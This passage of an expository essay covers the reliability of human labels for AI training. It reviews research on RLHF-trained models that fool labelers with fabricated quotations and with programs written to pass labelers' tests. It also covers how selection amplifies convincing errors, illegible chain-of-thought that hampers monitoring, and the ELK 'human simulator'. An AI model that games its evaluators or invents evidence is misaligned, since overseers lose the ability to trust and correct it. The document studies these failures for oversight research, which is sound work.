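| Labelers' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

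The answers themselves were hardly more accurate after training. The last two rows count only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare errors on the same questions.

The labels for the reading task weren't much better than coin tosses before training. After training with the task-specific reward, they were worse than coin tosses, with an error rate of 58.5%. If about half of the model's answers were right, labelers approved wrong answers more often than right ones, and a program trained on these labels would learn to prefer wrong answers.

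Labelers made more mistakes after the model was trained, even though they tried as hard as before. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after training, but afterward they were more often fully confident in a wrong answer. An "I don't know" button would not have caught these errors.

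Both models invented evidence for wrong answers, but the trained one did it more convincingly. In one case it supported a wrong claim about scientific publishing with made-up quotations full of statistics, and a labeler wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test a labeler wrote. One of them passed only 27% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the labeler's first test.

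Wen and colleagues also report some correlations that show how much of this error people share. Labelers' judgments of programs had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program was correct, and 0.63 with each other. If two people's judgments had nothing in common except the truth, the correlation between them would be only

$$0.49 \times 0.49 \approx 0.24.$$

So most of their agreement must come from something other than correctness. It probably comes partly from people trying similar simple tests, because whether a program passed the two easiest tests predicted their judgments better (0.59) than its correctness did. A majority vote would therefore leave many of the mistakes in place.

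### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues present their result as something that ordinary training can cause unintentionally. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagree in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model, and they estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages contained too little information to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the options and the model's argument, without the passage.

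A model in this position can only learn to argue better. It can't learn to answer correctly, and its reward wouldn't increase if it did. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

Accuracy then rose from 49%, about what guessing would produce, to 72% after three changes: both the model and the general reward model received the full passage, a newer language model replaced the earlier one, and it reasoned before answering. With the newer model but shortened passages, accuracy barely improved, so most of the gain came from access to the full passage.

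This is strong evidence that the reading result doesn't describe well-designed training, but the labelers still approved more wrong answers after training. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that the corrected model still got wrong would fool people.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which Wen and colleagues say they withheld the passage on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long article either. This is reasonable to study, but the original paper didn't mention it. The experiment is best understood as a test of what happens when approval carries almost no information about correctness. Training then improves whatever approval does depend on, such as how authoritative an argument sounds.

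The programming result is less affected. The experiment cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Labelers could run the programs, so they had a much better chance of judging correctly than people given three minutes and a long passage. But there were only ten labelers, and the increase in their individual error rates was barely significant ($p = 0.049$).

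Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on correct answers instead of imitated approval. These models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. In these experiments, reinforcement learning made mistakes more convincing only when the reward could not distinguish a correct output from one that seemed correct.

### How selection makes a rare error common

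Errors that are too rare to matter in a random sample can dominate once somebody selects the outputs with the highest ratings. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question, and the developers keep the one that labelers rate highest. If 1% of the model's answers are wrong but look perfect, the chance that at least one of them is among the 100 is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

If such an answer always gets the highest rating, the developers will keep a wrong answer 63% of the time. The figure is about 10% with 10 answers to choose from and nearly 100% with 1,000.

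In this example, a labeler who makes no other mistakes correctly labels 99% of random answers but only 37% of the answers that the developers keep. Checking her labels on a random sample would reveal almost nothing about her labels on the kept answers, which matter most.

The calculation assumes that each answer independently has a 1% chance of being a convincing error, and that labelers rate every convincing error above every other answer. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

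| Assumption | Chance that the best-rated of 100 answers is a convincing error |
|---|---|
| As above | 63% |
| Labelers catch half of the convincing errors | 39% |
| Labelers catch 90% of them | 10% |
| Another 1% of answers are correct and look equally perfect | 43% |
| Another 9% of answers are correct and look equally perfect | 10% |
| All convincing errors concern one question in 100 | 1% |

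In the fourth and fifth rows, the developers choose at random between answers with the same rating. A good answer can be chosen if the model produces one, so the problem is worst on difficult tasks, where a model rarely produces an answer that is both correct and impressive.

The last row describes a model that always makes the same convincing error on one question in 100 and never makes one on the others. Generating more answers doesn't change how often a convincing error is selected, because every answer to that one question is wrong and the other questions have no convincing errors to select. Real models probably fall somewhere between this row and the first, because convincing errors are more likely on some questions than others. If 1% of all answers are convincing errors, selecting from 100 answers per question can produce a convincing error on at most 63% of questions.

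Random variation in ratings also weakens the effect, because a convincing error won't always get the highest rating. Asking more labelers helps only if they notice different things.

Reinforcement learning can select much more strongly than picking the best of 100 answers, which can make any kind of answer at most 100 times as common. The overtrained summaries had become more than $10^{108}$ times as likely. Each round of training can also start from the results of the last. If the developers trained a new model to imitate the selected answers, about 63% of its answers would be convincing errors, and the best-rated of its next 100 answers would almost certainly be a convincing error.

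The same arithmetic applies when a reward model selects the outputs and the rare ones are those it overrates. Anyone who reads a selected summary will notice if it is visibly broken, but reading it won't reveal a convincing error. A final human check therefore protects against the failures that Stiennon and colleagues produced on purpose, but much less against those in Wen and colleagues' study.

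Selecting outputs can make a measure less reliable even when nobody selects for the measure's mistakes. ROUGE is an automatic score for how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. It agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained to imitate people's summaries, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from models trained with preference feedback. ROUGE could apparently separate poor summaries from decent ones to some extent, but not decent ones from good ones.

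Developers measure convincing errors on tasks where they know the answer, but Leike worries that a system may become better than people at recognising which tasks people can check, and behave well only on those. The calculation would then start from a measured share of convincing errors that is too low.

### Reasoning that people cannot follow

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers often reward only the final answer, so training may favor reasoning that leads to correct answers whether or not a person can follow it.

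The best-known examples come from OpenAI's model o3, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". *The unintelligibility is ours*, an online discussion of such text, offers two possible explanations. One compares unreadable reasoning to personal notes, which may be hard for anyone but the writer to understand. The other is that the model's style slowly drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person. The phrases probably don't express anything more efficiently than English, since repeating a word would be an odd way to save space.

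These suggestions have different consequences for labels. If the words are leftovers that play no part in the reasoning, a labeler misses nothing by not understanding them. If they work like private notes, she is in the same position as the person with the Finnish condolence letters, and someone who knew the shorthand could label them better. A labeler can't tell from the text which is true.

In other models, such text seems to be rare. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scored the legibility of five models' reasoning on difficult science questions, mathematics problems and abstract puzzles. Scores ran from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text that is easy to follow throughout. The average ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B, or about 3.9 out of 4, to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. No text scored below 2.

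This result may not generalise far, partly because the scores came from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than from people. Gemini gave much lower scores to text that the researchers had deliberately garbled, for example by replacing words with random ones or translating the text into an invented language. But a language model might still follow naturally occurring text that a person can't. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows all the ways in which reasoning might become illegible. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes limits to using language models as judges of legibility, and difficulties in reproducing the behaviour of OpenAI's models in open ones. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, instead test whether weaker models can use the reasoning.

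Emmons and colleagues scored only reasoning that ended in a correct answer, because they didn't want a model's confusion on problems that were too hard for it to affect the result. This makes sense for their purpose, and the scores show that correct answers from these five models seldom came with unreadable reasoning. But without scores for wrong answers, we can't tell whether unreadable reasoning is more often wrong.

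Each text also received a separate score for completeness, based on whether it contained all the steps needed to reach the answer. Average completeness scores were 95% to 99%. The two scores can differ widely, since a complete argument in a language the user can't read would get 0 for legibility and full marks for completeness. Conversely, some of GPT-OSS 120B's reasoning was easy to follow but never mentioned or supported the solution it finally gave.

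### Useful text that people rate poorly

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared what people think of reasoning text with how useful it is for training. They collected DeepSeek R1's reasoning on questions about which events happened at the same time, and kept only cases where its answer was correct. Another model wrote summaries of this reasoning and explanations of the answers. An algorithm generated the fourth kind of text, which was short, verifiably correct reasoning. The researchers then trained four smaller models on each kind.

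R1's original reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, but people rated it worst. A hundred participants, 25 for each kind of text, rated five examples on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | R1's reasoning | Summaries | Explanations | Algorithm's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understood the reasoning" | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
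| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The algorithm's reasoning got the best ratings overall but was among the least useful for training. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports the same pattern of ratings.

A score of 3.46 is above the middle of the scale, so participants found R1's reasoning tiring rather than unintelligible. Its length may explain both results. The summaries had to be under 100 words, while R1's reasoning tends to be very long, which makes it tedious to read but gives a smaller model more to learn from. Still, the experiment shows that people's ratings of a text can be a poor guide to its usefulness. If Bhambri and colleagues had chosen their training text by these ratings, most of their models would have been less accurate.

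The ratings for consistency with the facts are more puzzling. All of R1's reasoning led to correct answers, and the summaries described that same reasoning, yet participants rated them much more consistent with the facts. Perhaps R1's reasoning contained false starts that the summaries left out. Or participants who had trouble following the text may have marked it down on everything, in which case the question about facts would have measured readability instead.

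### When "bad" means "I could not read it"

Suppose a labeler has to rate a correct 3,000-line proof as good or bad, but doesn't know its notation. If she rates it "bad" because she can't follow it, her label may be accurate about the proof's readability. But it gives no information about whether the proof is correct, because she would have given a false proof in the same notation the same rating.

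Whether a low rating for an unreadable proof is a faulty label depends on what the label is meant to measure. A proof that students can't read is bad for a textbook, but the rating is useless, and possibly harmful, to someone who needs to know whether the theorem is true. The label doesn't include the rater's reason for disliking the proof, so a reward model trained on it will give lower scores to correct proofs in the same notation.

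Both purposes are common with reasoning text. If developers want correct answers, they can often ignore the reasoning and check the answer. Leike makes this point about chess, where people can see who won without understanding either player's strategy. But Emmons and colleagues want people to be able to read the reasoning so they can notice when a model plans to do something harmful. For that purpose, "I can't follow this" is the warning developers need, even if the answer is correct.

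A cautious developer might tell labelers to reject anything they don't understand. This would catch some convincing errors and reward the model for explaining its outputs. But it would also reject outputs that work for reasons that are hard to discover. A chemical process may give reliably better results long before anyone can explain why, and labelers following this rule would reject it along with processes that don't work.

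The rule is also hard to apply because people usually understand only part of an output. A reviewer may follow every line of a change to a program, sincerely say she understands it, and still not foresee how it will affect other software. The rule therefore works best on text that is visibly strange and does little about readable programs with hidden bugs.

Labelers sometimes approve outputs they can't read. After training, Wen and colleagues' model wrote less readable programs, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, but people approved them more often. When labelers couldn't follow a program, they relied on their own tests, which the program usually passed. The rating of an unreadable output may therefore depend on whether the labeler counts the confusion against it or falls back on a check that is too easy.

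## Is there a correct label where a concept has no settled use?

A 3,000-line proof in unfamiliar notation is either correct or not, even if no labeler can tell which. But the question of whether the stool with a four-inch backrest is a chair may not have a correct answer. If it doesn't, it makes no sense to call anyone's label a mistake. Philosophers have argued about such cases since at least the 1940s, mostly using much stranger examples.

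### Cases that no definition covers

In a 1945 paper on verifiability, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined a creature that looks, feels and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Should we call it a cat with extraordinary properties, or a member of a new species? The example illustrates what Waismann called *open texture*. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor any other fact determines whether the word applies. Waismann's German term meant the porosity of concepts, and according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), William Kneale suggested the English version.

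Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but Shapiro and Roberts point out that people could agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. Open texture is harder to remove because nobody can foresee every doubt that might arise. Suppose chemists define gold by the light it emits, then find a substance that passes all the chemical tests for gold but also gives off a new kind of radiation. The old definition was good enough to separate gold from the other metals people had met, which was all anyone had needed it to do.

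J. L. Austin made a similar point about a goldfinch in *Other Minds* (1946). Somebody identifies the bird by all the usual signs, and then it does something outrageous, such as exploding or quoting Virginia Woolf. Austin thought we wouldn't know what to say then, but we wouldn't conclude that we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch. W. V. Quine, reviewing a book on identity in 1972, doubted that words have any logical force beyond what people's past needs have given them. If he was right, the meaning of "goldfinch" doesn't settle whether the exploding bird is one.

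If we wouldn't know what to say about a case, it doesn't follow that nothing would be correct to say. In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Ben-Yami (2025) criticises Waismann for not satisfactorily separating points about meaning from points about knowledge. Similarly, when a labeler says "I don't know", there may be an answer she doesn't know, or there may be no answer.

### How far to trust judgments about strange cases

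Philosophers often judge strange cases and use their verdicts as evidence about knowledge, personal identity or morality. Edouard Machery argues in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) that many of these verdicts are unreliable. He cites experiments in which people's answers varied with their background, or with the order and wording of the cases. He blames this partly on the cases, which are unusual and tend to separate properties that normally occur together.

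Shapiro and Roberts quote an example of this from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The woman who produces an egg normally also carries the child and brings it up, so for a long time people could use the word "mother" without deciding which of these roles mattered. Reproductive technology can now divide the roles among three women. Machery's argument suggests that people's verdicts about who is the mother will be unreliable, since they have had little practice with such cases. Blackburn concludes that it is fruitless to ask which woman is the real mother. Machery and Blackburn could both be right, because people may give unstable answers precisely when no fact settles the question.

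Timothy Williamson defends thought experiments in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) by arguing that people judge imaginary cases with the same abilities they use every day to apply concepts and work out what would happen if things were different. On this view, these judgments don't rely on a special faculty of intuition, and a general doubt about the abilities behind them would extend to ordinary judgments too. Some unusual cases also get fairly consistent answers. Machery and several colleagues found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States tended to deny that someone knows something if her belief is justified but true only by luck.

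Williamson's reply rebuts a blanket rejection of such judgments. But people can be excellent at judging familiar cases and poor at judging others, as Lang and Baum found when they asked people who could read digits to place a boundary between blended ones. The consistent answers across four countries are evidence of reliability, which doesn't guarantee validity. It seems best to ask whether each strange case still has the features that people normally rely on, and whether those features still favor the same label.

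### An image halfway between two digits

Suppose a program blends a handwritten 5 and a handwritten 7 equally, and people split evenly over which digit the result is, as they did for some of the digits that Wei and colleagues generated. There are at least four views on its correct label.

One view is that people's answers define the correct label. This is plausible for digits, because people write them to be read. If every competent reader takes a mark for a 7, it is hard to see what could make it a 5. When readers split, a defender of this view can say that the image is neither simply a 5 nor simply a 7, and that there is no further fact beyond how the answers split. Anyone who wants a single label has to specify who votes, how long they may look and what majority is enough, and each choice could change the result.

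Another view is that a concept can apply to something even if no one can currently tell that it does. Gold is the best example. People used the word long before they knew about atomic numbers, but many philosophers hold that it referred to the same element all along. If so, a convincing imitation was not gold even if every goldsmith of the time accepted it. Shapiro and Roberts call this the received view of *natural kind terms*, words for categories that exist in nature whether or not anyone has noticed them. They take no position on its metaphysics but ask how anyone could tell which words are natural kind terms.

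"Seven" is not a natural kind term, but a writer's intention can determine the correct label for a digit, much as an underlying nature does for a natural kind. The 7 that a scanner smeared is still a 7 because its writer intended one. Nobody wrote the blend, so it has no hidden identity to discover.

On a third view, the correct answer is what people would say after ideal reflection, with all the relevant facts and unlimited time. Today's majority can therefore be wrong through haste or ignorance. For the blend, reflection would probably change little. People would learn that the image is half 5 and half 7, and most would presumably answer "neither".

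The last view is that there is no correct label until somebody makes a decision. Shapiro and Roberts say that a community that meets an unexpected case can rule one way or the other, let the word have two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Some decisions still suit a given purpose better than others. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce and biologists group them with oranges, and neither is wrong. A bank might rule that a clerk must check any cheque with an unclear digit, while a researcher studying perception might record the blend as "5 or 7".

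Courts often have to make such decisions. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* examines the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's use of open texture. Hart discussed a rule against vehicles in a park, which leaves it unclear whether roller skates count. A judge faces a forced choice because she has to rule on the case in front of her. Unlike most labelers, she gives reasons, and her ruling can settle later cases.

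This last view fits the blend best, but it is easy to misuse because disagreement alone doesn't show that there is no correct label. Reviewers also disagree about whether a program has a bug, even though that is a matter of fact. None of the four views supports storing a single "7" for the blend as if it were the same kind of evidence as a label on a clear 7.

### Letting a majority decide what an image shows

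Researchers who test a classifier's robustness usually assume that a small alteration doesn't change an image's correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small alterations that did change it. In one example, altering 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but classifiers trained to ignore small changes still label it 3.

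Saying that the answer "3" is now wrong requires a standard of truth. The paper's definitions refer to an oracle that gives each image its true label, or puts it in a "garbage class" if no label fits. In the experiment, 40 people took the oracle's place. An altered image counted as a different digit if at least 70% of the people who labeled it gave the same new answer.

People were nearly unanimous on unaltered digits, with everyone giving the same label to 98 out of 100. In a set of 100 images with a few altered pixels, 55 became a different digit by the 70% rule, 34 kept their original label, and people reached no consensus on 18. (These published counts add up to 107, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

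Whether a classifier succeeds can depend on which labels it is judged against. Other researchers had proved that one classifier would keep the right answer on at least 87% of test digits if no pixel changed by more than 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 images altered within this limit, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with people on only 12%. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that the original labels remain correct.

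Tramèr and colleagues also prove that a formula for the size of a change cannot easily replace human judgment. A distance measure is *aligned* if two images of the same digit are always closer together than two images of different digits. With an aligned measure and one labeled example of each digit, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the closest example. Finding an aligned measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem.

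People's answers are a reasonable standard when people agree, since a mark that nearly everyone reads as a 5 is no use as a 3. The standard is more arbitrary when people disagree. If each person were equally likely to call a blend a 5 or a 7, ten labelers would still reach at least 70% agreement on one of the two by chance about a third of the time, and twenty labelers about 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues accepted the most common answer as the true label when they tested most of the classifiers, so an image could count as a 5 even if fewer than half of the people had called it one.

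### Asking only questions with a clear answer

Many questions about the physical world have correct answers that don't depend on what people say. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A person watches through a camera and says whether the diamond is still there. If a thief swaps it for a convincing fake, the person will wrongly say yes. The system may have predicted the swap, so Christiano and colleagues ask how to train it to report such facts.

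"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares two ways a trained system might answer questions. A *direct translator* puts the system's knowledge into human terms, and a *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching a video of the events. If people judge every training case correctly, both give the same answers and fit the labels equally well. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistakes.

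Christiano and colleagues avoid most of the philosophical problem by restricting the questions. They count a training method as a failure only if the system gives an unambiguously wrong answer despite having the information to answer correctly. If someone steals the diamond and leaves a fake, for example, it is clearly wrong to say the diamond is still there. They set aside cases where the right answer is unclear, such as replacing the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, likewise described its aim as getting honest answers to "straightforward" questions.

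When a question is unclear, a closely related one is sometimes clear. Suppose someone replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute, using parts that look identical. It may be unclear whether it is still the same chair, but the claim that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it is plainly false. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking why things look as they do, and following the explanation back until it reaches something ordinary. If an AI system builds a strawberry from scratch, people don't need to settle whether it is a real strawberry to find out that it didn't grow on a plant.

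The restriction is sensible for research, because a method that fails on clear questions will not be much use on unclear ones. But somebody still has to judge which questions are clear, and people can be confident about a question that later turns out to rest on a false assumption.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for cases where the concepts used to define a goal break down. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he gives the example of the ether, the medium through which physicists once thought light travelled. When physicists abandoned the ether, some of their earlier results still held, but they had to find a new framework and extend the old results into it.

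Christiano and colleagues give a similar example about people who think that bad air, or miasma, causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, an AI system that knows about viruses should probably tell these people that miasma was present, because the pattern they have noticed has a real cause. It should not tell them this if a poisoner made the guests ill. Old uses of a word can thus rule out some ways of extending it to new cases, even when the theory behind the word was wrong. Several ways may still remain, as with "mother".

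### Does an alien form of life matter morally?

Christiano and colleagues think that judging whether some alien form of life is morally valuable may require concepts people don't have yet. The four views lead to different results on this question, although they led to much the same result for the blended digit.

If people's present answers define the truth, a survey could find it. The best argument for this view is that morality is a human practice, so there may be no standard outside what people care about. But most people in many past societies accepted slavery, and few people today would say that their acceptance made it right. Present answers may also be unstable, since people who have never thought about alien life would have to form a preference while answering.

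People also have reasons to doubt their more settled values. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that make them poor guides to what is right. For example, if people recoil from slimy creatures because their ancestors avoided disease, their disgust is weak evidence about whether a slimy alien matters morally.

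Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, adds that people's values might fail in new conditions. Machine-learning systems often go wrong on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. Even a well-intentioned AI system could give people new powers, or put them in unfamiliar circumstances, faster than their moral thinking can adapt.

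This is an argument by analogy, and the experiments on perturbed images support it only partly. People mostly ignored perturbations that fooled standard networks, but perturbations from robust networks changed most of their answers. People can also notice that a situation is strange and stop to think. Careful reasoning has worked well in places very unlike those where humans evolved, but it can lead people to accept a persuasive but wrong argument.

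Those who think that a concept's correct use can differ from people's current judgments can say that slavery was always wrong, just as the imitation was never gold. They could be right about alien life too. But we can identify gold by measuring its atomic number, and nobody has a comparable test for moral value. Even if a correct label exists, we may have no way to check whether labelers are getting closer to it.

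Ideal reflection also explains how a majority can be wrong, without assuming that moral facts exist independently of people. Christiano and colleagues outline a practical version. A person chooses whom she would most trust to decide for her, usually a near-future version of herself. That person chooses the next, and so on, until somebody late in the chain understands enough to answer. Each person only judges whether the next one is in good condition to continue, so nobody has to judge alien life today.

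Examples from Christiano and colleagues show how much depends on those conditions. In one, a person watches an advertisement designed to make her devote her life to paperclips, and years later she sincerely approves of the result. They suggest comparing her with the many versions of herself who saw other advertisements, almost none of whom care about paperclips. In another, people slowly lose their minds in any atmosphere except the normal one. Most possible versions of a person would then have lost their minds, so the same comparison would favour them. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give extra weight to conditions like those to which humans are adapted. This rule is reasonable, but people have to adopt it before the reflection starts, so reflection can't be its only justification.

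If there is no fact until people decide, they can choose how to treat the aliens but can't discover that they chose wrongly. That is easy to accept for a blended digit, where a bad rule causes some inconvenience, but much harder when the decision could harm creatures who had no part in making it. Still, Quine's doubt applies to "morally valuable" at least as much as to "goldfinch", and reflection might leave thoughtful people permanently divided.

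There is no agreed way to choose between these views, but anyone who isn't certain that present answers define moral truth has a reason not to treat today's labels as final. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reaches a similar conclusion about the reward functions used to train AI systems. He argues that nobody can write or learn a "universally correct" reward function in advance and that systems will inevitably face unfamiliar situations, so it is important to detect those situations.

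### Written rules for doubtful cases

People who collect labels write instructions because they need the labels before philosophers agree on what a concept means. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to detect sentences in which a character in a story is injured. Labelers read three sentences from a story and a fourth that continued it, then decided whether the fourth introduced an injury.

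"Injury" needed a long definition. The fourth sentence counted if, on the most natural interpretation, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier one was worse than expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut and had to have begun by the end of the sentence. Illness and death counted too. A separate document covered more edge cases.

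The rules worked very well on ordinary text, where two labelers disagreed only 0.39% of the time, but the labelers disagreed on 10.2% of examples that people had written to get past the classifier. In one of these, a man promises to text about the weather if he manages to wound somebody, and the fourth sentence is his message predicting snow. The sentence doesn't mention an injury, but in context it means that he has wounded somebody.

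Labelers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". In training, Ziegler and colleagues treated "Unsure" as "Yes" and broke ties by choosing the label that leaned further towards injury. They wanted a conservative classifier because they were studying how to avoid even rare failures. These rules are based on which mistakes would be worse, and using them doesn't require believing that every doubtful sentence describes an injury. But the stored label no longer shows which sentences were doubtful, so it could mislead someone who reused the data to study how people understand injury.

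Doubtful cases can also make up most of a classifier's errors once it makes very few. In a test on ordinary text, the final classifier missed only two of 2,447 injurious examples. In one, a character says "You didn't look so good last time I saw you", which probably means that he was hurt or ill, though the researchers note that he could have been drunk. The other refers to someone's past life, which implies that a person once died. The researchers called this example "technically injurious" but far from a direct description of injury. A slightly different labeling rule could have made both of the classifier's answers correct.

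Because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labelers, people labeling the ordinary test examples had no "Unsure" option. Ziegler and colleagues removed that option for the adversarial test examples too, for consistency, and as a result labelers marked many borderline examples "Yes".

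## How can uninformative labels be detected, and what can be asked instead?

An "Unsure" button is an easy way to find uninformative labels, but it only works when people notice that they can't tell. Developers can also repeat a question, reword it, swap the order of the options, offer other plausible answers, or include items whose answers they already know. These tests detect different kinds of bad label, and most of them miss errors that labelers share.

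### Checking labels against each other

Suppose a labeler picks the better reply in 100 pairs, then labels the same pairs again a month later. If she guesses at random whenever she can't tell, she will change about half of her guesses, so 15 changed answers suggest about 30 guesses. The true number is higher if she remembers some of her earlier guesses, and lower if she has really changed her mind about some pairs. Repeating every question doubles the cost, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset. They found no easy way to screen labelers in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. That finding relies on their inconsistency ratio, which can penalise attentive people.

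Rewording a question reveals answers that depend on its phrasing. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores to prompts that had only minor differences in wording. But this test requires someone to judge that both versions mean the same thing, and labelers may reasonably disagree, as some may have with the survey's two prompts about a nuclear reactor.

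Swapping the order of two replies can reveal that a labeler favors one side, which repeating the question in the same order cannot. The table shows how four imaginary labelers would do if the better reply were on the left in half of the pairs.

| Labeler | Same answer when the question is repeated | Same reply chosen when the order is swapped | Correct on items with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
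| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks on the left | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer reply | 100% | 100% | 50%, if length is unrelated to quality |
| Judges correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A "cannot tell" option helps with labelers who would otherwise guess at random, if they are willing to use it. It should be separate from "about equal", which is a judgment about the replies. Someone who can't read Finnish has no reason to think that two Finnish letters are equally tactful. Some people will press "cannot tell" to save effort, and developers can detect this by including a few very easy items.

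Researchers can test how much of an image people used to choose a label by offering close alternatives. For example, people might be shown the fooling image that AlexNet labeled a volcano. If they still choose "volcano" when the other options also have a glowing orange part, they have probably noticed more than the color. The result depends on which alternatives the researcher thinks of. The options should also include "none of these".

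### Why shared errors pass these tests

Repeating, rewording and swapping compare labels with other labels, so they can't detect a habit that the labelers share, such as preferring longer replies. These labelers also won't press "cannot tell", because they have a reason for their choice. Close alternatives will reveal the habit only if one of them is both longer and worse.

To detect labelers who consistently misread a criterion such as "helpful", Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing them about what they think it means and testing statistically whether different groups treat particular items differently. The test can show that groups read the criterion differently, but not that everyone misreads it in the same way.

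To expose an error that labelers share, developers have to compare the labels with something that doesn't depend on the labelers' judgment. They can plant items with known answers, but these have to include the kind of item that misleads people. If an error affects only 1% of items, it takes about 300 randomly chosen test items to have a 95% chance of including at least one that it affects. Creating difficult items on purpose is more efficient, for example by inserting a subtle bug into a working program. However, inserted bugs may be easier to find than natural ones, and if the "known" answers come from experts, the experts may share the error.

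The other option is to wait for outcomes. A program that reviewers approved may crash, or a recommended treatment may fail. These outcomes can reveal errors that nobody thought to test for, but they come late, may have other causes, and can't reveal errors that have no visible consequences.

### Choosing questions that people can answer

These tests can show that a label is uninformative, but they don't supply a better one. Sometimes a program can avoid the problem by predicting which questions people will find hard. *Asking Easy Questions* compares two ways for a robot to choose what to ask. An established method called *volume removal* looks for questions whose answers the robot can't predict. If the robot gives answer $q$ a probability of $P(q)$, the method in effect maximizes

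$$1 - \sum_q P(q)^2.$$

With two possible answers, the maximum score is 0.5, which any question reaches if the robot assigns both answers equal probability. A robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, may therefore ask someone to compare 4.9 with 5.1. A question comparing two identical movements also gets the maximum score, although the answer would give the robot no information.

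Expected information gain avoids this because it also takes the person's own uncertainty into account, so two identical movements score 0 bits.

The researchers tested both methods with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method a question came from. People found the questions chosen by information gain easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. However, participants had first ranked the task's relevant features, such as speed or distance, to help them answer consistently, so labelers who have never thought about their preferences might do worse.

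A robot can use the same approach to decide when to stop asking questions. It should stop once the downsides of the best remaining question, such as the time the person spends answering it, outweigh its value.

All of this depends on a model of the person in which a choice is hard only if she values the options nearly equally. In one version, people can also answer "About Equal", and the model predicts that they will do so 46% of the time when two options are exactly equal in value. But the model doesn't account for choices that are hard for another reason, as with the Finnish letters. To avoid those, a program would also need information about what the labeler can perceive and understand.

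### Asking about imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, let a program invent its questions but try to keep them realistic. Their method, ReQueST, first learns how an environment works, for example how a view of the road changes as a car steers. It then looks for an imaginary course of behaviour $\tau$ that maximizes

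$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

Here $J(\tau)$ estimates how useful a label on the behaviour $\tau$ would be, $p(\tau)$ is how likely the behaviour is under the learned model, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If $\lambda$ is zero, the program may select behaviours for labelling that people can't make sense of, and if $\lambda$ is very high, it selects only ordinary ones.

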